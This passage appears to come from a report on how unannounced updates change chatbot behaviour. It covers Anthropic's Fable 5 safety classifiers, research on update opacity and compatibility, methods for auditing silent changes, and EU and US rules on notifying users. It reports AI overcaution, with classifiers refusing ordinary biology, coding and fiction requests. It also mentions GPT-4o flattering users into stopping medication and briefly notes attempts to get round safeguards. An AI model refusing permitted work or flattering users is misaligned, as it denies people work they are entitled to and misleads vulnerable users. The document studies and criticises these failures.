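Requests about biology are hard to sort into safe and dangerous because the same work can serve both purposes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Blocking every question about toxins would have obstructed that research, but a classifier that allowed any question with a claimed medical purpose would be easy to get around.

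Before the update of 7 August, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what its classifier blocks. It calls these rules the classifier's constitution, which is separate from Claude's own statement of principles. The new version described harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then created training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research while allowing more everyday questions.

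| Kind of request | At launch | After the August update |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding symptoms or laboratory results | Usually sent to Opus | Usually answered by Fable 5 |
| Learning biology | Usually sent to Opus | Usually answered by Fable 5 |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Sent to Opus | Still sent to Opus |

In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the fallbacks it removed were probably false positives, but the figure counts all fallbacks, including justified ones. If the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the new one flagged 150, the fall would be 85% whether those 150 included all 20 harmful requests or only 10. To show that the update did not let more harmful requests through, Anthropic would have to publish the share of harmful requests, including disguised ones, that each version caught.

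Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the new classifier's release on the company's own apps and platform to 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a time, some customers therefore had stricter biology limits than others on the same model.

### What users noticed

There is little independent evidence about these changes. A few days after Fable 5 returned in July, DeepLearning.AI reported complaints that the model was censoring basic biology questions and restricting coding more than before. The coding complaint matches Anthropic's warning. The biology complaint is harder to connect to the July update, since Anthropic had blocked almost all biology from the start. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, so some users may have first encountered the old biology limits in July.

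AInauten's *Fable 5 returns with stricter safeguards and Opus fallbacks* relays another website's account of a benchmark on which the July version scored about 10 points lower than the June version. Scores reportedly fell most on tasks about monitoring running software and hardly changed on tasks that connected different systems. More frequent fallbacks to Opus could explain this pattern, but it was not always obvious which model had answered.

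Other evidence comes from individual cases. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, one developer asked Anthropic on GitHub to allow work on "non-research lab management systems". The article's headline is misleading because Anthropic's figure covered sessions in which any safeguard intervened, whatever the user typed. A greeting could still trigger a safeguard, since the classifiers also check memory, files and search results.

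Mowshowitz encountered the classifiers only when he asked Fable 5 about its own system card. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Fable 5's data retention rules were an obstacle for some organisations. Anthropic required all traffic on the model to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. The Decoder reported that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this requirement, since its other Claude models ran without any retention.

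### Changes after August

Anthropic has since used similar refusal labels for other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It has also introduced a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards, while the stricter limits remain for everyone else.

Anthropic kept the restriction on AI development but changed its examples of restricted work. In June it had named pretraining pipelines, training infrastructure and chip design. By October its help page no longer mentioned pretraining pipelines and had added kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Kernels are the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. This change fits the national-security reason Anthropic gave after the backlash. Because the page gives only examples, work on pretraining pipelines may still be restricted.

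Anthropic also began charging for some refusals. In August, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers paid nothing if Fable 5 refused a request before producing any output. By September they had to pay for such refusals if the request involved biology, AI development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic said this would disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

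Anthropic originally worried that a visible safeguard would be easier to probe, and charging for refused requests makes probing more expensive. But the deterrent is modest. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), a million attempts of 400 tokens each would cost $4,000. Honest developers would also pay for the classifier's mistakes, at $5 for each mistaken refusal of a request containing 500,000 tokens of code.

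Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that false positives are uncommon in these categories. Its developer documentation mentions a low volume of false positives, and its help page mentions its lowest false-positive rates. In a category with few requests, the number of false positives can be low even if most flagged requests are false positives. Anthropic has not published the rates.

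## What outsiders can find out about an update

After most updates, outsiders can send requests and read the answers, but they cannot inspect the model, its training data or the classifiers around it. Customers who want to know how often Fable 5's safeguards misfire, for example, have to measure it themselves. A published prompt, such as Grok's, reveals only one part of a system, and a test score covers only what someone chose to measure, such as the empathy of GPT-4o's successors.

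### Why the same question gets a different answer

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) introduced the term "update opacity". An update is opaque in this sense only if even experts who inspect the model cannot explain why the old and new versions answer differently.

Not understanding an update differs from not understanding a single answer, which involves only one version. Suppose the novelist from the earlier example learns that Tuesday's version refused her poisoning scene because it named a real drug. That explains the refusal, but not why Monday's version wrote the scene with the same drug name. To explain the difference, she would need to know how both versions treat drug names, and Monday's version may no longer exist. Common explanation tools, such as those that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a diagnosis, have the same limit because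 they describe only the current version.

Hatherley's examples come from medicine. A doctor enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. She already had to weigh the system's diagnosis against her own, and now she also has to weigh the two versions' diagnoses against each other. The newer version is not always right, since adding training data can make a model worse for some groups of patients. But she may assume it must be better, or accept its diagnosis because she is tired.

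One objection is that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. Doctors also change their minds, and medical bodies revise clinical guidelines without every reader learning why. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes by people also do harm, and mentions the confusion over protective equipment early in the Covid pandemic. He replies that a colleague can explain why her advice has changed, and that one system can affect millions of decisions at once. A chatbot will also explain a change if asked, but it normally has no access to its earlier version, so its explanation is a guess.

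### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

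In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the old version makes 50 mistakes, all on younger people, and the doctor catches them because she checks predictions for that group. The new version makes 20 mistakes, all on elderly people, whose predictions she no longer checks. Although the software is more accurate, 20 patients now get the wrong decision, up from none.

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score. Of the cases that the old version got right, it is the share that the new version also gets right:

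compatibility = cases both versions got right / cases the old version got right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. In the doctor's example, the score is 930/950, or about 98%, even though all the new errors fall in cases she no longer checks, because the score weights every case equally. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a local form of compatibility, which covers only the cases where a particular user trusts the system.

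The researchers tested the effect of updates in a game with workers recruited online. An AI called Marvin judged whether box-like objects were defective, and the player could accept its verdict or give up any reward for that round in exchange for a perfect check. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. The researchers set the true labels at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could only learn where Marvin made mistakes, for instance on blue squares.

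Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and 85% of the time after an update halfway through the 150 rounds. For one group of players, its errors kept the same pattern. A second group got a compatible update, which limited the errors to part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares. A third got an incompatible update, which moved the errors to objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. The compatible update improved the players' results. Players who got the incompatible one did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, until they had learned the new pattern.

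The loss could exceed the gain because of how the game paid. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin could earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Wrongly accepting Marvin's advice once cancelled 80 rounds of that improvement. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, so the result applies less to low-stakes uses such as a chatbot drafting birthday messages. The players also learned after every round whether they had been right. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a family quarrel may never find out whether it was right, and so may never adjust.

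Ordinary retraining does not reliably produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and their replacements on 5,000, then averaged the results over 500 runs. In the table, ranking quality is the probability that a classifier rates a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Prediction | Type of classifier | Ranking quality, old | Ranking quality, new | Compatibility |
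|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Failure to repay a loan | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Failure to repay a loan | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

Every replacement ranked cases better than the old version, but each got wrong at least 24% of the cases the old version had got right. Few real updates use 25 times as much training data as the previous version, so the problem is probably smaller in a typical update than in these results.

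### Three remedies

Hatherley considers three ways to reduce update opacity. One is for developers to build tools that compare versions of a model and explain why their answers differ. Researchers have done little work on such tools. These tools would probably share a weakness of existing explanation methods, which only approximate a model's reasoning and can produce reassuring explanations even for an untrained model. They would also give busy doctors more to read.

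Developers could also publish a report with each update, listing changes in performance, training data, known limits and biases. This becomes impractical if they update a system every other day. The report would also describe the model in general, while the user wants to know about one case. For example, if the new version refuses a nurse's medical question, she could not learn why from a note that it refuses fewer such questions than before.

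The remaining option is to make updates more compatible. Training normally penalises a model for each error, and Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. If *L* is the usual penalty for a case, the new one is

*L* × (1 + *λ*) where the old version was right, and *L* where it was wrong.

The developer chooses *λ*. In experiments, a moderate value made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but pushing compatibility higher made the new model noticeably worse. The experiments also tested training the new model to imitate the old one, but this encourages it to copy the old one's mistakes.

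People rely on a system in different ways, so *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users. In one test, the method improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another.

Judging compatibility also requires agreement on the right answer. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition or test. Agreement is even harder for a conscience patch, because the developer may be changing its view of the right answer. If the developer has decided that the model should no longer write realistic poisonings, it will count the model's refusal to write one for the novelist as a correction, while she will count it as a new error. Checking compatibility can reveal accidental changes in ethical behaviour, but it cannot show whether a deliberate change was justified.

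Given these limits, Hatherley suggests that interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. This is realistic for a risk score based on a dozen measurements, but nobody can yet build a general chatbot that way.

### Which changes should developers announce?

Hatherley returned to the problem a year later with Andrea Ferrario in *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026). They argue that information about an update has to reach people in a form they can use. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed. In other cases a record exists, but users cannot access it or cannot understand it in the time available. Announcing every change would not help, because users would stop reading the announcements.

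They propose a threshold. The developer chooses several measures of how well the system works, records them when it is first deployed, and repeats them after each update. It announces an update if the measures have moved far enough from their starting values:

announce if |*m*₁(now) − *m*₁(start)| + … + |*mₙ*(now) − *mₙ*(start)| > *ε*.

Here *m*₁ to *mₙ* are the measures, and *ε* is the largest total change a developer can leave unannounced. The sum is the simplest version of the rule, but a developer could weight some measures more than others.

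Suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of requests in each of three equally common categories: medicine, fiction and programming. After an update it refuses 1%, 12% and 2%. The overall rate is still 5%, so a developer would see the total change of 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 percentage points only by tracking the categories separately. The rule therefore protects novelists only if the developer measured fiction on its own.

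Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the proposal with software that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient, transfer them or keep watching them. The developer retrains it after the hospitals upgrade their scanners. Overall performance improves slightly, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. A short banner on the doctor's screen would mention this group and link to details, while auditors would get a full record.

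Without a notice, a junior doctor in the example does not know about an update made four days earlier, and she keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred. The developer can prove that the software stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the software arrived, but neither can prove that she knew about the change.

The proposal has not been tested on real users. The simple rule compares each version with the original, which helps catch slow drift over many small updates. But a rollback brings the measures back towards their starting values, so the rule might not require an announcement. An unannounced rollback would surprise people who had got used to the newer behaviour. A developer could avoid this by also comparing each version with the one just before it.

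### What people notice by themselves

Few users would notice a subtle update if nobody announced it. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied this with software that searches historical photographs for a person's face. Each participant in their online experiment completed eight searches. For each search, the software used a face-recognition model from either 2017 or 2021, chosen at random, and participants did not know which. The newer model returned fewer and more precise results, a visible clue, but participants still had difficulty noticing the change.

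In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying American Civil War photographs kept diaries for two weeks. Although they knew about both models and could switch between them, they developed conflicting theories of how the models differed. Users had similar disagreements about ChatGPT's router. Users' confidence in an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is right.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested how people react when a system's explanations change but its answers do not. Participants judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous. For each one, they saw an AI's prediction and the two features that had influenced it most, such as cap texture. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. Depending on the group, the new model highlighted all, about 60%, or about 10% of the features the old one would have. All three groups saw identical predictions.

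Participants noticed that the explanations had changed, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the AI's advice. A further experiment used loans, which people know more about than mushrooms. Participants trusted the updated model more and were more satisfied with it if its explanations had moved closer to what they already believed, and less if they had moved away. Its recommendations were again the same for every group. Users can therefore feel that an update has made a system better or worse when the quality of its advice has not changed.

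Wang and Yin told participants about the update, so their study does not show that people would notice an unannounced one. Both studies also used narrow tasks with clear outputs. A chatbot's answers vary randomly, which makes a change harder to recognise.

### The same refusal rate, different refusals

Published refusal rates can hide changes that matter to users. Suppose an outsider sends the same 1,000 prompts to two versions of a chatbot. Each version refuses 50 of them, so the refusal rate is the same, but both versions refuse only 20 of the same prompts.

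| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 920 | 30 |
| Old version refuses | 30 | 20 |

The refusal rate is 5% before and after the update, but the outcome changed for 60 prompts. A developer could truthfully report that refusals had not increased, even though 30 people could no longer do something they used to do. If all the prompts were harmless, so that every refusal was a mistake, the compatibility score would be 920/950, or about 97%.

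Some of the 60 differences may be due to chance, like those between Larsen's repeated runs of the same model. To estimate how many, the outsider should have sent the prompts to the old version twice before the update, because that version is usually unavailable afterwards. If those two runs differed on 10 prompts, most of the 60 differences probably came from the update. If they differed on 55, there would be little reason to suspect an update.

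### Why one user cannot detect a small change

When the overall rate does change, detecting it takes far more prompts than most people send. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the two versions refuse shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of prompts, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

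For a rise from 5% to 7%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 prompts per version. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. Someone who sends ten comparable prompts a day would need about seven months with each version, and the developer would probably have changed the system again by then.

With 100 prompts per version, the user would expect five refusals before the update and seven after it. In about a third of such trials, the stricter version would refuse no more prompts than the old one. Large changes are much easier to detect. If the refusal rate jumped from 5% to 50%, 20 prompts per version would normally be enough. So complaints on a forum are better evidence of a large change than of a small one.

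Sending the same prompts to both versions reduces the number needed to detect a change, because prompts that get the same treatment both times no longer add noise. If the update adds refusals for 2% of prompts and removes none, about 400 prompts are enough. If it also removes some refusals, more are needed. To make this comparison, an outsider has to choose the prompts and save the old version's answers before the update.

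### Finding the inputs that changed

A more useful report would identify the kinds of request that a service handles better or worse after an update. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) call such a report a ChangeList.

To find out what an update changed, an analyst runs the old and new versions on the same data and looks for groups of similar inputs where performance has shifted. The data seldom come with labels for every property that might matter, so software has to suggest the groups. The analyst then decides what the members of each group have in common and checks that the shift in performance is real. Eyuboglu and colleagues built Mocha, an interactive tool for this work, and applied it to three updates of commercial machine-learning services.

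They found over 100 meaningful groups on which performance had changed significantly. In 63 cases, an update had improved the service overall but made it worse on a particular group. Similarly, a conscience patch could make a chatbot refuse fewer requests overall but more requests about sexual health. A ChangeList can reveal this only if the test data include enough requests of the affected kind. The analyst also needs answers from both versions and, as with compatibility, a standard for judging which answer is better.

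### Tests for silent changes

Other methods do not judge whether a model has become better or worse, but only whether it has changed. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect several answers to each prompt from the service and from a reference model. They then measure how similar the answers are within each collection and between the two:

difference = similarity within the first + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them.

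If both collections of answers come from the same model, the test result should be close to zero. The researchers' best test compared the answers as strings of text. It had a median detection rate of 77% across the alterations they tried, using an average of ten answers per prompt. When they checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released.

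Llama's parameters are public, so anyone can run an original copy for comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with the models behind ChatGPT. An outsider would have to compare current answers with ones saved earlier, and could detect only changes made since those were saved.

Collecting enough answers every day for many services is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method. Some services can report the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. The researchers request a single piece of output, record these probabilities, and test whether their averages have changed. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

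This sensitivity is a drawback for studying ethical limits, because a single training step can set off the alarm without having any effect a user would notice. The method also requires the service to report probabilities, which ordinary chat apps do not do. It tests the model itself, so it could miss a change to a safety classifier.

### Long-running audits of refusals

Audits that repeat sensitive questions over months come closer to what users care about. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's refusals also became much shorter, with less explanation. With 100 questions, chance could plausibly explain GPT-3.5's increase but not GPT-4's decline.

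*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, an automated system that repeatedly tests models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse. The paper reports evidence that the system can detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced.

An auditor who tests a service every day and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time should expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if the service never changes. A stricter standard for each test reduces false alarms, but then the auditor needs more prompts or will miss more real changes. Auditors also have to test the product that people use. The comparison by Kirgis and colleagues showed that an audit of GPT-4o through the API alone could have given a badly misleading picture of ChatGPT.

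### The reason for the change

Even a perfect audit cannot reveal why the developer made a change. A chatbot could start refusing the same questions about medicines whether the developer had found evidence of harm, settled a lawsuit, responded to a regulator, switched to a cheaper model that happens to be more cautious, or made a mistake it has not yet noticed.

Ferrario and Hatherley list the reason for an update among the things a developer might disclose, in plain terms such as a correction or a response to changed data. A statement that brief would fit many updates, and an outsider could not check it without the developer's internal records. For example, Fable 5's safeguard on AI development responded to the content of requests, so customers could not have told from the refusals which of Anthropic's three stated reasons had been decisive.

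## What notice and choice the law gives users

Outsiders can seldom find out why a developer changed a chatbot, but European Union consumer law requires companies to tell subscribers about many such changes and sometimes lets subscribers cancel. The rule is Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which covers digital services that a company supplies over a period of time. Member states implement the directive through national law. The directive protects consumers, so a professional novelist might not be able to rely on it.

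### When a company may change a service

A company has to keep its service "in conformity", which means that the service matches the contract and has the qualities consumers can reasonably expect. Article 19 does not restrict updates that are necessary for this. A company may go further only under certain conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
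- The company informs the consumer clearly.
- If the change harms her access to the service or her use of it in more than a minor way, the company informs her reasonably in advance and in a form she can keep, such as an email. This notice describes the change, gives its date and explains her right to cancel or to keep the unchanged version.

In the last case, she can cancel free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. She loses this right if the company lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version remains in conformity. She cannot require the company to offer the old version.

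### A subscriber who writes crime stories

Suppose Marta lives in Spain, writes crime stories as a hobby and has paid €240 in advance for a year's use of a writing assistant. A few months later the developer retrains the model, and it starts refusing to write murder scenes.

The developer could argue that Article 19 does not apply because the update was necessary to keep the service in conformity. That would be plausible if the old model had been putting usable recipes for poison into its stories, but it is hard to defend refusing to write any stabbing on the same grounds. In the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the European Union mentions security updates as a way to keep a service in conformity, but does not mention ethical limits.

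If Article 19 applies, Marta's contract must contain a valid reason for the change. The examples in the recitals are a new technical environment, a larger number of users and "other important operational reasons". Preventing harm may well qualify, but a clause that lets the developer change anything at any time probably would not, because it gives no reason. If the developer already foresaw the limit when Marta subscribed, and the limit makes the tool worse than consumers can normally expect, she would have had to agree to it expressly, for instance by ticking a box.

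The least certain point is whether the harm to Marta is more than minor. The test is objective and depends on the service's purpose and what is normal for services of the same type, so Marta's disappointment does not decide it. If the developer sells the tool to crime writers, the loss of murder scenes is surely more than minor. For a general chatbot, where fiction is one use among hundreds, a court could decide either way, and the developer would have a better case if rival chatbots refused the same scenes. The directive dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and neither Article 19 nor its recitals mention refusals or a chatbot's manner.

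If the harm is more than minor and the developer emails Marta on 1 March about a change planned for 15 March, she can cancel until 14 April. If the email does not arrive until 20 March, she can cancel until 19 April, and the developer has broken its duty to tell her in advance. If the developer never tells her, the 30 days arguably never begin.

If Marta cancels with seven months left, she gets back €140 of her €240. She can also ask for the stories she created with the tool, in a common file format. The company does not have to hand over content that is useful only inside the service. For someone leaving a companion app, that exception might cover the stored memories that made the companion seem to know them.

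Leaving does not give Marta the old behaviour back, so a right to leave is little use to people who object to an update because they are attached to the system. She has a stronger right if the developer broke the conditions of Article 19 and the change also left the service out of conformity. She could then ask the developer to restore conformity and, if it did not, seek a lower price or cancel. But she would have to show that the service fell short, and a handful of refusals would be weak evidence unless she had saved earlier answers to the same requests. The directive also provides for consumer organisations to bring proceedings, and an organisation could collect such answers from many subscribers.

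Article 19's rules on modifications do not apply when Marta moves to a new version of the tool by agreeing to a new contract, but they probably do if the developer replaces the model under her existing subscription.

### Laws that depend on risk

Other laws impose duties because a change may be dangerous, whether or not it affects a subscriber's use of the product. Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a "substantial modification" if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will need a new assessment after such a change. An ordinary writing assistant is not usually high-risk.

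California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53*, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the report lists the release date, supported languages, kinds of output and intended uses, among other things. A developer could supply all of these without disclosing that the model now refuses requests it used to accept, such as writing murder scenes.

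The update to Marta's tool would probably fall below both thresholds. It gives the model no new abilities, leaves its general purpose unchanged and makes it less willing to describe violence, so it looks harmless or even beneficial in terms of risk. The number of disappointed subscribers doesn't affect this. Loosening a limit is more likely to reach a threshold, because it can make dangerous help easier to get.

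SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many of the harms that chatbots do to their users. The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A model that encourages people to stop taking their medication, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, might harm more than 50 of them, but in separate conversations rather than in a single incident.

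Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". A company's rules on crime fiction would not normally belong in such a framework.

### Approving changes in advance

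The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for future updates by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each.

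*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance documents do not create legally enforceable duties. They describe how the agency expects to handle manufacturers' applications.

A similar plan for Marta's writing assistant might let the developer adjust its limits on violence as long as each version passed two fixed tests. Each version would have to refuse at least 98% of requests for usable instructions for killing someone, and no more than 3% of harmless crime scenes. The developer could release an update that refused 2% of the harmless scenes at once, but would need fresh approval for one that refused 20%. Before every update, the developer would have to measure how often the assistant refused harmless scenes.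 Several of the companies in earlier cases either did not measure such errors or did not publish the results.

A plan works only for changes that someone foresaw. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so a plan written that spring would probably not have included one. Users also learn nothing from a regulator's approval. The stroke software in Ferrario and Hatherley's example stayed within its approved limits, but the doctor who relied on it did not know it had changed. The AI Act has a comparable gap, since changes that a developer planned and had assessed at the outset do not count as substantial modifications.

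### Oversight in proportion to the update

No regulator could examine every small update in depth. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes matching the scrutiny to the kind of update. The OECD hosts the article on its website but does not endorse it. The right-hand column applies the proposal to examples, but only the example of Le Chat's web search comes from the article.

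| Kind of update | Proposed oversight | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities, features or platforms | Full risk assessment | Web search in Mistral's chatbot Le Chat |
| Minor performance improvements and developer tools | Simplified assessment or none | The GPT-4o update of April 2025, as OpenAI first described it |
| Safety improvements | Encouragement | The stricter Fable 5 classifier of July 2026 |

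The proposal would still create a good deal of work. The research behind it found that 61.1% of the 143 updates it examined could increase systemic risk (risk that spreads widely through society) because they added features, improved capabilities or reached more people. If all of these needed a full assessment, most updates would have to go through one.

The examples also show how sorting updates by purpose can fail. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, so under that system it might have escaped close review, even though it became dangerous for some users. Safety updates can block legitimate work or distress the people they are meant to protect. A fast procedure for safety updates is reasonable, but it should include a count of the harmless requests that the new version blocks.

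The proposal partly addresses the first problem. It acknowledges that changes are hard to define and measure in a way that ensures a large jump in capability gets reviewed. It recommends clear thresholds and continued monitoring of how updates affect behaviour. It also recommends standard public documentation of every model change, which would help Marta more than the risk assessments would.

Businesses that build products on someone else's model also need this information. In the article's hypothetical example, a start-up's mental-health assistant begins giving dubious advice after a routine update to the underlying model. The start-up has to withdraw the product, even though it made no changes.

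### Can a supplier change a model that a customer already runs?

A large customer can protect itself against unwanted updates by running the model on its own secure systems. A 2026 court case raised the question of how much protection this gives. The US Defense Department (called the Department of War in the court papers) wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

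In a March filing, the Defense Department argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" during military operations if it felt its limits were being crossed, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. The internal recommendation behind the designation cited Anthropic's ability and need to update its product continuously.

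Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it was running in a secure government system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes a declaration to this effect by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, who also stated that the model did not change or degrade by itself. The government's lawyer told the court he was not aware that the department knew of any way for Anthropic to update the model without the department's consent. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company added in a later appeal filing that the department could test models before deploying them.

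By August the government had backed away from the claim of hidden access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no such access and ruled the designation unlawful.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute, which did not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California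 court had described what may be the same incident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Claude's ordinary commercial version, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. As of 20 November the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

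Ramasamy's statement addresses the concern that Anthropic could alter a copy already in use, but Anthropic still decides how the next version will behave. The department can at least test that version and keep the old one if it objects. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can change the model at any time, and subscribers depend on the company to tell them about changes.

### Notice when a fix is urgent

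Article 19 contains no exception for emergencies. If OpenAI had needed to give two weeks' notice before withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, vulnerable users would have had that version for two more weeks. The article's requirement of notice "reasonably in advance" may allow very short notice in such a case. OpenAI could also argue that a chatbot that praises people for stopping their medication is not in conformity, so fixing it falls outside Article 19. A regulator may leave no time for notice, as when the Italian authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

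Advance notice can also help people who misuse a system. If X had announced in January 2026 that Grok would stop undressing people in photographs in two weeks, some users would have hurried to make more of these pictures. In cases like this, a company should announce the change only when it takes effect.

Anthropic argues that visible safeguards are easier to probe. That is a reason to withhold technical details, such as a classifier's threshold or the wording that gets past it, but Marta doesn't need those details to decide whether to stay. A notice that her assistant no longer writes realistic murders would be enough, and an attacker could learn the same thing from a few refused requests.

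A company that cannot explain an urgent change immediately could explain it soon afterwards. SB 53's 30-day deadline for justifying changes to a safety framework would be a workable model for urgent changes to a chatbot's limits. Many other changes, such as a new tone or the retirement of an old model, can wait until users have had time to prepare. OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers far less notice than it gave developers when it withdrew GPT-4o from each group, although neither withdrawal was an emergency.
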